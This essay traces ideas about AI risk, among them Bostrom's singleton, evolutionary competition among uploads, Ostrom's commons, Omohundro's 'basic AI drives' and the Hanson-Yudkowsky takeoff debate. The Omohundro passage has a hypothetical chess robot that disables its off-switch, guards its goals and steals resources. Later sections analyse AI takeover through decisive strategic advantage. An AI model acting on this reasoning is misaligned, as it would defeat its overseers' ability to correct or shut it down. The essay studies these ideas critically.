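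Bostrom argued that human preferences are out of evolutionary equilibrium. A man who wanted as many descendants as possible would spend his time donating to sperm banks, and hardly anyone does. People want sex, company and children to bring up, and evolution has not yet adapted these desires to contraception. Culture could restore equilibrium faster than genes. Bostrom's example was the Hutterites, a religious community that rejects birth control and in which the average woman has nine children. Uploads could restore it even faster, because their population might double in days, and Bostrom followed Hanson in expecting their incomes to fall to subsistence.

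Bostrom described two futures in which the winners of evolutionary competition might be worthless by human standards. In the first, uploaded minds outsource more and more of their thinking. An upload gives up arithmetic because a rented module does it better, then stops choosing its own words, and finally hands over its decisions. Uploads that keep these abilities are outcompeted. The resulting economy might be rich and intricate, with nobody conscious in it to benefit. In the second, the workers remain conscious but do nothing except drudgery, because humour, art and friendship no longer help anyone reproduce.

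Bostrom raised the objection that joking and dancing might persist as signals of hidden quality, just as the peacock's tail persists because only a fit bird can sustain one. He doubted it, partly because much display in nature serves sexual selection and uploads would copy themselves without sex. An auditor could also inspect a mind directly, which would take fewer resources than judging it by its displays. And some wasteful signals have no value in themselves, such as the potlatch ceremonies of the Kwakiutl in the American Northwest, at which rival chiefs destroyed great quantities of their own wealth.

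A society would struggle to stop unwanted variants from arising. Error-correcting codes can make copying almost perfect, but new variants would also come from recombined modules, learning and new ideas, and a society that prevented all of those would stagnate. Some people alive today would also gladly copy themselves and give up leisure, and Bostrom saw no ethical way to remove them.

The remaining option is to change the incentives. A government could tax outsourcing and subsidise what Bostrom called eudaemonic agents, those who stay conscious and keep their hobbies. Bostrom argued in ecological terms that the government need not reshape every niche, because many of the other agents would be harmless or useful, as other species are to people now. Only agents that shrank the niches open to eudaemonic agents would be a threat.

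He gave three reasons why a free market would not do this on its own. The more efficient agents might steal from the others or capture the government. The values of the eudaemonic agents might drift. And even if a million people wanted such agents to exist in the far future, each would leave the others to pay for them.

### How fast a small advantage takes over

Bostrom gave no figures for the selection step, so suppose 99% of a population enjoys life and grows by 2% a year, while the other 1% works without pause and grows by 2.5%. If growth is continuous, the ratio of the small group to the large one starts at 1/99 and grows in proportion to e^(*gt*), where *g* is the gap between the growth rates and *t* is the time in years. The two groups are equal in size when e^(*gt*) = 99, so *t* = ln 99 / *g*, or about 4.6 / *g*.

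With a gap of half a percentage point a year, the hard workers make up half the population after about 920 years. Fast-copying software might have an advantage of 50 percentage points a year, which would shorten the time to about nine years. If the software doubled every ten days and the rest barely grew, it would take 66 days.

After 920 years, however, the people who enjoy life would be almost a hundred million times as numerous as at the start. Bostrom distinguished a falling share from extinction. He thought that even a falling share would be a disaster, because the faster group would use up resources that might have supported better lives. The slower group would die out only if the two also competed for the same limited resources, which they would do long before either had grown a hundred-million-fold. The calculation also assumes that the gap in growth rates stays fixed for the whole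 period, which is a poor assumption for human customs over nine centuries, though a better one for software over nine years.

A tax that took half a percentage point off the faster group's growth would stop the process in the first example. But a country that levied the tax would grow more slowly than a neighbour that did not, and the same arithmetic would apply to the two countries. Bostrom therefore thought selection would reappear at each higher level until there was no higher level left.

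Not everyone in these circles accepted that selection would operate at all. Yudkowsky and Perry Metzger argued about it in January 2004 on SL4, another futurist mailing list. Yudkowsky listed the requirements for noticeable selection, among them frequent death to free up resources, substantial heritable variation and many generations. Metzger answered them one by one. He wrote that single-celled organisms with no fixed lifespan still evolve, and that slight advantages build up like compound interest. When Bostrom's paper reached SL4 that October, a member named Michael Wilson replied that he and several others had already had their "former libertarian ideals gutted" by thinking about life after superhuman AI. One message proves little about a movement, but this one suggests that reasoning about selection could lead a free-market enthusiast away from free markets.

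### What counts as a singleton

Bostrom's short note *What is a Singleton?* (2005), published in a philosophy journal in 2006, defines the concept. A singleton stands alone at the highest level. It must be able to prevent any internal or external threat to its existence and supremacy, and to control the main features of its territory, such as taxation.

A dictatorship, a superintelligent machine or a democratic world republic could meet this definition. So could a moral code that told people to favour others who followed it. Once enough people had adopted the code and could check on one another, the rest would find it in their interest to join. Bostrom also allowed for a world in which all advanced cultures come to share the same basic values.

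Critics often miss this breadth and picture a tyrant or a machine, and usage within the field has encouraged them. LessWrong's wiki entry *Singleton* gives as examples an AI that has gone through an intelligence explosion and a world government armed with mind control and surveillance, though it adds that a singleton could allow diverse forms of organisation internally.

The breadth also weakens Bostrom's conclusion. He wrote that the one essential property all singletons share is the ability to solve global coordination problems. If anything with that ability counts as a singleton, the claim that only a singleton can solve a global coordination problem is nearly true by definition. The only substantive part left is the requirement that the arrangement cover everyone and be able to defeat every challenge to itself.

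Bostrom thought the main benefits of a singleton were that it could prevent arms races, the race for the cosmic commons, extreme inequality after one group makes a technological breakthrough, and bad evolutionary paths. He warned just as clearly that if a singleton goes bad, "a whole civilization goes bad", whereas other states can overtake or invade a bad state, take in its emigrants or set it an example. A singleton might also be wasteful, and an attempt to create one by force could start a war.

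Bostrom had less to say about how a singleton would govern. Torres later pointed out that no police force can work across light years. Bostrom had considered this in a note to the 2004 paper and called it "at root a technical problem" that the singleton could solve by building a desire to obey its basic laws into every colonist it sent out. A political scientist would probably have asked who writes those laws, who interprets them a million years later, and what happens when two colonies that both want to obey the laws disagree about their meaning.

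### Commons without a ruler

Bostrom's argument lacked evidence about how people share resources. His 2004 references included Malthus, studies of human fertility, the biology of costly signals and Ronald Coase's economics of the firm. They did not include the political scientist Elinor Ostrom, whose *Governing the Commons* had come out in 1990 and who shared the 2009 Nobel prize in economics.

Ostrom was answering Garrett Hardin, a biologist who argued in 1968 that people will ruin any resource they hold in common unless the state manages it or divides it into private property. Bostrom reasoned similarly. He showed why private choices in a market would fail to preserve eudaemonic agents, then turned to an authority that could tax and ban. Some two decades later, at the Centre for the Governance of AI, Assadi returned to Bostrom's problem in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* and used Ostrom's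 work to argue that there are options besides the state and the market.

One case is the fishery at Alanya in Turkey, where in the 1970s the fishers agreed to limit the number of licences and divided the water into numbered spots far enough apart that the boats would not interfere with each other. Each fisher drew a spot by lot and moved along by one every day, so that everyone had a turn at the good places. Anyone who found another boat in their spot had good reason to complain, so the fishers policed the agreement themselves. Assadi also cites farmers in Switzerland and Japan who have avoided overusing common land for centuries, and farmers in Spain and the Philippines who share scarce water without central control.

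Ostrom later developed the idea of polycentric governance, in which many overlapping authorities rule. It appeals to critics of the singleton because no single authority is above the others.

Bostrom's defenders have a good reply. Ostrom deliberately chose small cases, each within a single country and involving between 50 and 15,000 people. Her successful commons had clear boundaries, and one condition she identified was that governments respect the users' right to organise. Even the fishers of Alanya relied partly on government. By Ostrom's account, they deposited their list of spots with the mayor and the local police, and national law gave cooperatives some authority over local arrangements. More important, a Swiss village does not have to outgrow its neighbours, because the state stops them from seizing its pasture, and Bostrom wanted a singleton to play that role for the whole world.

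This reply does not fit every case. The Swiss village of Törbel wrote down rules for its alpine pasture in 1483, long before a modern Swiss state existed to protect it. Governments have no ruler above them, yet Assadi points out that they cooperated to phase out CFCs, chemicals that damage the ozone layer. The treaty restricted trade with countries that stayed outside it, which gave them a reason to join. This is close to the self-enforcing code that Bostrom counted as a possible singleton, although the treaty covered only one group of chemicals.

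Bostrom also discussed the ozone layer in *Existential Risks*, where he wrote that imperfect enforcement may be good enough for ozone-destroying chemicals, but that a single breach could be fatal with self-replicating machines. So the disagreement is largely about how much cheating an arrangement can survive, which depends partly on how fast the cheats grow. Ostrom's fishers could overfish, but they could not copy themselves. Overlapping authorities have centuries to notice and respond if cheats gain half a percentage point a year, but only weeks if cheats double every ten days.

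People who work on AI eventually took up her ideas. *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (2020), published thirty years after *Governing the Commons*, cites Ostrom's paper on polycentric responses to global environmental change. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) applies her design principles to AI directly.

### Bostrom's concession about alliances

Bostrom himself described a way in which less efficient agents could survive without a singleton to protect them at the start. When two kinds of organism compete for one niche, the less efficient kind usually dies out. He first applied this rule to eudaemonic agents, then wrote that it was "not at all clear" that it would hold, because they could negotiate and plants and animals cannot. A war over resources would probably not set all the efficient agents against all the eudaemonic ones. Coalitions would bid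 for members, and some eudaemonic agents would get good terms from the side that eventually won. If technology let everyone commit permanently to an alliance, the winners could not betray these agents afterwards.

Bostrom called this a costly and risky detour, because the victorious alliance would itself be a kind of singleton and people might as well create one directly. But his argument assumed that allies would stay committed permanently and that one side would finally win. A scholar of international relations might have asked what happens if alliances keep shifting and nobody wins. Weak states have sometimes lasted a long time in such conditions, because each strong neighbour preferred a buffer to a rival on its border. Belgium was protected in this way from the 1830s until Germany invaded it in 1914.

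Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, took the point about cooperation further, arguing that selection among uploads would favour groups of related copies willing to sacrifice themselves for the group. Such groups might override human values, but they might also make global coordination problems easier to solve, in which case competition could produce coordination as well as destroy it.

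### Do states keep merging?

Bostrom thought it more likely than not that Earth-originating life would eventually form a singleton. He argued partly from history, relying on *Nonzero* (1999) by the journalist Robert Wright. People have gone from hunter-gatherer bands to chiefdoms, city-states, nation states and international organisations, and if the trend continues it ends in a single order.

Specialists had already measured the trend. In *Expansion and Contraction Patterns of Large Polities* (1997), Taagepera estimated the "effective number" of independent political entities over 5,000 years. This is one divided by the sum of the entities' squared shares of land or population, a measure political scientists also use to count parties. Ten equal states have an effective number of ten, while one state with 90% of the world's land and ten with 1% each have an effective number of about 1.2.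 The number fell from nearly a million to 24 by area, and from about a thousand to 15 by population.

Other researchers also expected a trend toward political unification. Peregrine, Ember and Ember's *Predicting the Future State of the World Using Archaeological Data*, published in 2004, the same year as Bostrom's paper, used 289 archaeological cases to forecast political integration. *Upward Sweeps in The Historical Evolution* (2005), a working paper from the University of California, Riverside, predicted that the growth of states would probably end in a single world state. Bostrom did not cite this kind of research, but it would have supported him.

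Taagepera's curves would have given Bostrom a much later date, however, because they reach a single world polity around the year 4000. *How the Number of States Has Decreased, and What Is Ahead* (Taagepera and Nemčok, 2024) updates the estimate to about 3700 by area and 5000 by population. The 1,300-year gap between these two dates is a reason not to rely on either. If a singleton forms this century, some new technology will have to be responsible, because the old trend is far too slow. Bostrom, who discussed technology separately, expected better surveillance and lie detection to help a singleton form, and thought cryptography might make some kinds harder to establish.

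Historians would also have told him that polities break up. Empires have repeatedly collapsed, and the United Nations had 51 members in 1945 and has 193 now, mostly because colonial empires dissolved. *Fission, Fusion and Quantisation in Global Political Evolution* models this process, starting with villages that have more disputes as they grow. The pattern also varies by region. China tended to unify while Europe stayed divided, and *The Fractured-Land Hypothesis* (Fernández-Villaverde, Koyama and colleagues, 2020) used a model of terrain and farmland to study whether geography was the reason. If it was, the trend depends on local conditions that world totals hide.

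*Evolution of Complex Hierarchical Societies* attributes much of the growth of societies to warfare, which favoured groups that could cooperate on a larger scale. A singleton would have no rival to fight, so that pressure would disappear once it formed, and something else would have to hold the world state together. Bostrom regarded the lack of external competition as the singleton's chief advantage, but on this theory it might also be a weakness. Hanson has since worried that a world government would slowly rot without competitors.

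Assadi makes the simplest objection. No state has ever ruled the whole world, so history so far has always involved competing entities. Even a world government that lasted a million years before breaking up would cover only a tiny part of the time life on Earth has left.

### Caplan's warning

Bryan Caplan gave an early warning about world government in his chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks*, previewing the argument on the economics website Econlib in 2005. He argued that totalitarian states need reliable successors to last. But while free countries exist, a totalitarian state that seals itself off falls behind them, and one that stays open exposes its future leaders to demoralising influences. Caplan concluded that the great technological danger is anything that solves the succession problem, and the great political danger is any movement towards world government.

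A global regime could stagnate safely because it would have no outside world to fall behind. Caplan thought stagnation might even make it more stable, since "avoid all change" is an easy rule to follow. In an Econlib post (2008), he quoted his estimate of a 5% chance that a world totalitarian government will emerge in the next thousand years and last for at least another thousand, though he told readers he had never lost a night's sleep over it. He also warned that exaggerated fears of doom might be used to justify unifying the world, when "unification itself is the greater threat".

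Bostrom was aware of this danger. He co-edited the book that contained the warning, and in 2002 he had listed a repressive global regime among the existential risks. At the end of the 2004 paper, he acknowledged that a singleton might raise the risk of permanent oppression. He and Caplan differed over which danger was greater, and neither had much evidence. Caplan was extrapolating from a handful of twentieth-century regimes, most of them short-lived, and Bostrom gave no probability for the evolutionary disaster that a singleton was supposed to prevent.

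### Assadi's three ways out

Assadi restated the problem without assuming that the outcome must be bad. In an "evolutionary future", competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. The main example is the spread of agriculture. Farming produced more food from the same land, so farmers became more numerous and tended to win fights with hunter-gatherers over territory. Yet early farmers had more malnutrition and disease. Nobody chose this for humanity or could have stopped it. The example gives Bostrom's argument a large historical case that archaeologists can study, which it had lacked.

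Assadi allows for three ways to escape such a future. One is a world government, and another is strong coordination among many powers, for which Ostrom's evidence is relevant. The third is a lasting advantage for defence over attack, which would let a community ignore its competitors. The people of the Andaman Islands, for example, kept their way of life for thousands of years because farmers could not reach them by sea. Bostrom claimed that only a singleton would work, but on Assadi's account it is one of three options. Bostrom's definition of a singleton is, however, broad enough to include some kinds of coordination as well.

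If competition must prevail when there is no world government, no strong coordination and no lasting advantage for defence, the probability of an evolutionary future is at least the probability that all three are absent. That is the probability of no world government, times the probability of no strong coordination given that, times the probability of no lasting advantage for defence given both. Assadi does not recommend any figures, but 60%, 50% and 70%, for example, would give 21%. Putting each at 20% would give less than 1%, but this requires 80% confidence in each safeguard even if the earlier ones have failed. The estimate also leaves out the chance that humanity dies out or loses control to AI first, so Assadi scales it down.

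Assadi is cautious about acting on the argument, because competitive pressure may be very hard to stop and promoting a world government could bring about the tyranny that Caplan feared. Assadi suggests that AI systems could preserve a civilisation's values indefinitely, because they need not age or die, and that longer human lives would allow leaders to stay in office without end. Either would help humanity choose its future and keep to the choice, but would also solve the problem of succession, as Caplan thought a lasting tyranny would have to.

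## 2008 to 2014: the lone rational agent and the dispute over a sudden takeoff

Bostrom had treated a singleton as something people might create on purpose, to restrain competition. Between 2008 and 2014 the early writers paid more attention to the possibility that a machine would become one without anybody intending it. For this to happen, the machine would have to seek power whatever its purpose and gain ability too fast for anyone to stop it. Steve Omohundro used microeconomics to argue that machines would tend to seek power. Hanson and Yudkowsky debated how fast a machine would gain ability, and neither persuaded the other.

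### A decision rule from economics

In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2007) argued that advanced AI systems of almost any design would develop "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present unless designers explicitly counteract them. He posted the paper online in November 2007 and published it in a conference volume in February 2008. His argument relies on the rational agent described in economics textbooks, although he was not an economist.

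Such an agent gives every outcome a number, its utility, that measures how much it prefers that outcome. To judge an action, it multiplies the utility of each possible result by that result's probability and adds up the products. This sum is the action's expected utility, and the agent takes the action that has the highest.

Omohundro's standard example is a chess robot that values only winning games. Suppose it expects to win 800 more games if left running, but there is a 10% chance its owner will unplug it before it plays any of them. Its expected total is 720 wins. If it can disable the plug in the time it takes to win four games, its expected total rises to 796. It therefore disables the plug, even if it has no fear of death.

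To explain why an AI would reason this way, Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a lecture he gave in Memphis in March 2008, relied on a theorem that goes back to the mathematician John von Neumann in the 1940s. According to the theorem, others can make an agent lose resources for nothing unless it acts as if it were maximising expected utility. Omohundro imagined somebody who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. If that person will pay $10 for each move to a preferred city, after three moves they will be back where they started and $30 poorer.

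Omohundro thought that rival firms and rival species find such weaknesses in one another, so markets and evolution both make agents more rational. But competition removes only the weaknesses that rivals currently exploit, while an AI that could inspect its own design might look for all of its weaknesses in advance and remove them. In his argument, competition and biology mainly explain how agents become rational. Strong competitors matter much less in his description of what the finished agent would do.

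### The drives one by one

Improving an algorithm takes resources once and helps for as long as the system runs, so a system with almost any goal has a reason to improve itself. Omohundro doubted that designers could prevent this. A program that cannot alter its own code might build a second program to do the forbidden calculations, or add a new layer on top of its code and alter that. In the lecture, the system does this work alone, without chip makers, power companies or people who test new versions, any of whom could slow it down.

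Careless self-improvement might change a system's goals, so Omohundro expected the system to write its goals down as an explicit utility function and protect them. A chess robot would resist being made to care about draughts as well, because it would then play less chess. A badly designed robot might value a high number in its internal win counter, and it could then simply raise the number. A robot that valued actual wins would gain nothing by doing this and would have a reason to keep the counter accurate.

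The exceptions to this rule do involve other agents. Shulman had suggested to Omohundro that a system might add a desire for revenge to its goals and tell its enemies, to deter them. Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, added that a very poor system might accept payment to promote somebody's products, and that a criminal one might accept law-abiding goals to stay out of prison.

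The drive to self-protection includes making and scattering copies, as well as staying plugged in. The argument for this drive depends heavily on the absence of effective law. If there is a 20% chance that the owner will catch the chess robot tampering with its plug and scrap it, the expected total for tampering falls from 796 to about 637, which is less than the 720 it can expect if it leaves the plug alone. With these numbers, any chance of capture above about 10% would deter it. The robot is dangerous only if the people around it are too weak or too inattentive to deter it from tampering.

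Energy, matter, space and time are useful for almost any goal, so Omohundro also predicted a drive to acquire resources. His chess robot breaks into machines and robs banks to get computers, chess books and tutors. Whoever reaches a resource first can use it for longer and keep others away, so such systems would also race into space. This resembles Hanson's account of colonists, but Omohundro reached it without using selection. Other agents appear in his argument as owners of resources, which a system could get through trade, manipulation, theft, domination or murder. The best method depends on how well the owners can defend themselves.

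Of Omohundro's drives, the drive to efficiency is the closest to textbook economics. He argued that a system should divide its resources so that adding a little more to any part would do equal good, which he called the resource balance principle. A firm follows the same rule when it splits a budget between workers and machines. An economist would also ask which parts the firm should buy from somebody else. Omohundro's robot hires tutors, but the principle covers only how it divides resources among its own parts.

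He finished the 2013 version by comparing the robot to a human sociopath. He wrote that sociopaths make up 4% of the population and that laws and enforcement usually keep them from doing harm. He wanted designers to give AI systems cooperative goals, and he wanted societies to build a similar legal structure for them. He therefore included institutions as a remedy, but only after working out the drives largely without them.

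### Must an AI be this kind of agent?

Writers on AI risk now use the term instrumental convergence for the general claim that agents with very different final goals will seek the same means, such as resources and survival. Yudkowsky (2013) illustrated it in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* with one agent that wants a galaxy full of happy beings and another that wants to fill space with giant cheesecakes. Both need energy and matter, and both would do better if they were more intelligent.

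This conclusion holds without most of the economics. A system needs a goal, enough understanding to see that certain means would help, and an opportunity to use them. It does not need feelings, perfectly consistent preferences, or a survival instinct. That last point answers the objection that machines would not care about being switched off because they did not evolve.

The main objection is that real systems need not be agents of this kind. *The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (Responsible Intelligent Systems, 2018), a post on a research project's blog, pointed out that a chess program's goals have no meaning outside the space of moves it searches. Unplugging the computer is not a chess move, so the program cannot plan to prevent it. This is true of ordinary chess programs, however strong they are. Omohundro's robot is different because he gives it a model of the world that includes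 its owner, its power supply and itself. The objection becomes weaker as developers build systems that carry out long tasks outside a game.

The theorem is also weaker than it looks. A traveller with circular preferences can lose $30 and then refuse to buy another ticket. Most people have some inconsistent preferences, and few go bankrupt because of them. An AI with small inconsistencies would gain little by turning itself into a strict maximiser, and it might lose something it valued but had left out of the utility function. Almost any behaviour also maximises some utility function, even sitting still, so predicting that a machine would rob a bank requires knowing what it values. The most alarming predictions come from simple goals with no upper limit, such as winning as many games as possible.

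Omohundro therefore made a good case that dangerous drives could arise in many designs, and a weaker case that they would arise in nearly all. Even a system with such drives might do little harm if the people and machines around it were equally capable.

### Hanson, Yudkowsky and the spread of ideas

Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about whether the rest of the world would keep up with an AI during a sudden takeoff, which they called "foom". They did so mostly on their shared blog in November and December 2008. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts, with guest contributions from Shulman and the economist James Miller.

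Hanson began with an imaginary company called UberTool, whose tools improve one another. It keeps the improvements secret until its costs are so low that it can dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would persuade an investor to believe this plan. The closest real case he knew was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 to use computers to make better tools for making tools. In 1968 Engelbart's team gave the first public demonstration of a computer mouse, along with video conferencing and hypertext. But the team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. Hanson concluded that most tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

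Yudkowsky called the comparison with a self-improving AI "such a flabbergasting notion" that he looked for the source of the disagreement. He divided history by what did the designing. Natural selection designed animals and human brains designed technology, but neither designer changed much in the process. Scientists have the same kind of brain as the first farmers. An AI that rewrote its own code would improve the designer, and he expected this to break every earlier trend. He drew much of his evidence from human evolution. For example, a human brain is about four times the size of a chimpanzee's, but four chimpanzees cannot do the work of one person.

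Hanson tried to test this theory against history. He reasoned that if changes to the designer matter most, the largest jumps in growth should coincide with them, and writing and science should explain the later jumps. He thought the record did not fit, because few people could write when farming began and what they wrote did not help farmers much. Yudkowsky replied that Hanson had read too much into his account, and admitted that farming "didn't cross my mind" when he was thinking of major innovations. He had not thought of deriving such predictions either, "partially because I'm not an economist". The exchange is unusually direct evidence that training affected what each of them noticed.

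It affected their views on trade too. Hanson reposted parts of "Dreams of Autarky", an essay from 1999 in which he complained that futurists imagine space colonies, factories and AI systems that hardly need anyone else. Modern producers depend on innovations from all over the world, so a group that cuts itself off gives up most of what others discover. Hanson also listed factors that determine how far the best competitor gets ahead, including leaked information, shared standards and reliance on one another's inputs, all of which narrow the gap. He thought leaks were the main reason farming and industry had produced many winners, whereas one form of life seems to have eliminated every other.

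Yudkowsky agreed with the list of factors but thought AI would be one of the unequal cases. In 2008 programmers could obtain data for a new AI system, but did not buy ready-made knowledge and plug it in. Two systems with different designs would store what they had learned in different forms, so neither could easily use the other's improvements, and the gains would stay with whoever made them. He also doubted that many specialised AIs could jointly match human ability, because a skill such as biological research draws on the whole mind. He compared this idea to a global economy that could make toasters but not light bulbs.

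Hanson and Yudkowsky also disagreed about what would happen to people if many AIs advanced together. Hanson expected AIs to rely on property rights and other institutions to keep the peace among themselves, and he thought exterminating humans would threaten those institutions. Yudkowsky answered that AIs could easily agree to exclude slow and defenceless humans from them. Hanson also wanted developers to show, perhaps through insurance, that they could pay for any harm their systems did, as he thought owners of dangerous dogs should.

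Shulman brought governments into the debate, doubting that any American or Chinese president who understood the situation would leave such a technology to a private firm. Hanson warned in reply that people who expect one side to win everything may start the race they fear. His argument came from economics, but it is close to the security dilemma in international relations.

Hanson argued from experience in AI as well as from economics. He had spent years in AI research, and part of his case was that he had seen researchers waste effort on new designs for systems that lacked content. He was also closer to Yudkowsky's view than some economists were. A blogger on Econlib agreed with Hanson that superintelligence would arrive gradually and in many places, if it came at all, but was surprised that he found it plausible.

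### Growth that feeds on itself

When Yudkowsky returned to the subject in 2013, he borrowed from economics to study the returns on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much ability a system gains by using its existing ability to improve itself. He explained the idea with Enrico Fermi's first nuclear reactor, which ran in Chicago in 1942. Each neutron in the reactor led on average to *k* new neutrons. If *k* is below 1, the reaction dies out. Fermi's reactor had a *k* of 1.0006, and its output doubled every two minutes. It doubled that slowly only because some of the neutrons were released late. If all of them had been released at once, the output would have doubled every tenth of a second.

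If each improvement to an AI led to a smaller one, its progress would eventually stall. If each round of improvement was slightly more than enough to produce the next, AI would gradually speed up the world economy, which is roughly the view Yudkowsky attributed to Hanson. If each round was far more than enough, the result would be an intelligence explosion.

A simple equation shows how much growth depends on the returns to ability. Suppose a system's ability, *y*, grows at a rate proportional to some power of itself, so that d*y*/d*t* = *cy*^*p*. If *p* is 1, a system that is twice as able improves twice as fast, and growth is exponential, like compound interest. If *p* is below 1, growth continues but each doubling takes longer than the last. If *p* is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the last, and a system that starts with an ability of 1 reaches infinite ability at time 1/(*c*(*p*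 − 1)).

The table shows three systems that start with an ability of 1 and improve at the same initial rate. At that rate, ability doubles every year if *p* is 1.

| Power *p* | Ability after 1 year | After 2 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.9 | 20 |
| 1 | 2.0 | 4.0 | 1,024 |
| 1.5 | 2.3 | 10.6 | Infinite after 2.9 years |

No real machine could become infinitely capable, because physics limits what finite hardware can do. Yudkowsky accepted this but thought the limits might be very far above human ability. The first column of results may matter more in practice, because after a year the three systems are so close that a rough measurement might not distinguish them.

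Hanson distrusted all equations of this sort. He wrote in the debate that dozens of factors usually speed one another up, and the total still grows exponentially. He argued that anyone can get growth to infinity by choosing two of these factors and ignoring diminishing returns. He asked how many powerful insights into AI design remained, and how quickly they would be found. Twenty insights that each doubled a system's effectiveness would multiply it by about a million, which he thought was "nowhere near enough".

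Yudkowsky agreed that no single law of growth fits history. Exponentially more computing power brings only steady gains in a chess program's rating, but evolution did not need ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to modern humans as it had needed for the step before. He also pointed out that Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, describes what human engineers achieve at human speed, so faster engineers should produce a faster trend. His argument against extrapolating from past economic growth resembles the Lucas critique in economics, which holds that a statistical pattern may break down when the behaviour that produced it changes.

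### Is intelligence one quantity?

The equation treats ability as a single number. Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard (2025), in *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research*, call this view realism. Realists think intelligence is one capacity that systems have to different degrees, while pluralists think there are many capacities, each suited to particular surroundings. Desert ants find their way home across featureless ground by keeping track of distance and direction. In a forest, where obstacles get in the way, landmarks work far better. Pluralists see no sense in asking whether the ant is more intelligent than an animal that navigates by landmarks.

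Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's 2007 definition of intelligence is a clear example of realism. It scores an agent in every possible environment, multiplies each score by a weight and adds up the results, so the ranking of agents can depend on the weights. Suppose one system scores 90 in mathematics and 40 in persuasion, while another scores 60 in both. The first has the higher weighted average, 65 to 60, if the subjects count equally, but the lower one, 52.5 to 60, if persuasion counts three times as much as mathematics.

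Yudkowsky defined intelligence as efficient optimisation across many domains, which is closer to realism. But he added that a system able to build a shell around a star would be worrying whether or not anyone called it intelligent. Hanson thought a sudden takeover was less of a concern if intelligence has many dimensions, because a system that led in programming might still need others for much else.

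Oldenburg and colleagues acknowledge a difficulty with pluralism: if every successful way of coping with an environment counts as intelligence, the word no longer distinguishes anything. Pluralism also doesn't imply that AI is safe, since a system can do great harm with one ability. In their account, realists worry mainly about superintelligence, while pluralists worry about separate threats in different fields. A takeoff depends on the abilities used in AI research. A system with those abilities could improve itself rapidly even if it were hopeless at everything else, but weakness in one essential part of the research could hold it back.

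### From a lead to world domination

Speed matters because it determines how large an advantage a head start gives. Suppose one project is six months ahead of its nearest rival and both improve at the same exponential rate. If ability doubles every six months, the leader is twice as able as its rival. If ability doubles every month, the leader is 64 times as able, because it has had six extra doublings. When the power in the equation is above 1, the ratio also grows over time. At a power of 1.5 and the rate used in the table, a project with a six-month lead starts out about 1.5 times as able as its rival and is 5.3 times as able two years later.

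Bostrom built on this point in *Superintelligence* (2014), where he introduced the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead large enough to let one actor dominate the world completely. In past races for important technologies, the leader was typically between a few months and a few years ahead. If an AI went from human level to far beyond it within days, it would probably do so before any rival had started. If the change took decades, others would have time to copy the leader's methods, hire its staff or steal its secrets. If it took months or years, Bostrom thought that the leader might gain a decisive advantage or rivals might keep up.

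A project with such a lead might not use it. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, and it did not use that monopoly to take over the world. Bostrom suggested that human organisations might hold back because their leaders may be uncertain of success or satisfied with less than total control, and because they have to keep their own side together. An AI that maximised expected utility might have none of these reasons, so he thought it more likely to seize control and form a singleton.

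This step depends on both Omohundro's agent and Yudkowsky's speed. A system that did not seek control would have no reason to take it, however fast it improved, and one that improved slowly would face rivals of similar strength. A historian might also question how decisive the American lead was, since conquest requires more than an advantage in one technology. The United States had few bombs in those years, and its public wanted the soldiers home.

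### The record to December 2026

No company had publicly pulled far ahead of the others by December 2026. The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In *The Epoch Brief - November 11, 2026*, it gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a record score of 174, five points above the previous best, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The top score had been rising by about 14 points a year, according to an Epoch AI analysis from September, so the lead was worth about four months of progress. Eight days after Fable's release on 9 November, Epoch AI reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that OpenAI's new model was roughly level with it.

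The best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are some months behind. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) named Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, as the leader among them in early December.

Hanson was right about leaks and shared standards. Most leading language models use versions of the transformer, a design that Google researchers published in 2017, and many developers start from weights trained by others. Yudkowsky had thought this trade in ready-made knowledge would be difficult, except perhaps between systems of the same design, but designs turned out to be much more alike than he expected. He was right, though, that a system good at one demanding job would tend to be good at many others. The leading models are generalists, and they arrived before the uploads that Hanson had expected to come first.

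It is harder to tell whether AI is speeding up its own development. METR, which evaluates AI systems, estimates the length of the tasks a model can complete with a 50% success rate, measuring length by the time a skilled person would need. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR found that this length doubles about every 3.6 months on its largely software tasks. At that pace, a six-month lead multiplies task length by about three, much closer to 2 than to 64. METR's first estimate, in March 2025, was a doubling about every seven months. A power above 1 would shorten the doubling time, but so would rising spending on computers and staff.

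*Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (OpenAI, November 2026) estimated that in October the company's agents completed 46% of the research tasks handed to them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. As pluralists would expect, such averages hide differences between kinds of task. The agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but at only 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves models.

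Google DeepMind saw no significant speed-up in its own progress, Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026). AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The company attributed one new model's above-trend score to more computing power and investment. But Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the company's leaders, soon afterwards called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains, The News International reported in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (November 2026).

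These accounts conflict less than they seem to. If AI did half the work of a project instantly and people did the rest at their usual pace, the project would finish only twice as fast. If AI did 90% of the work, it would finish ten times as fast, and automating the last few per cent would speed it up most. Yudkowsky made a similar point in 2008, writing that automating one step brings only a marginal gain while people still control many others. Modest acceleration today is therefore weak evidence against much sharper acceleration later.

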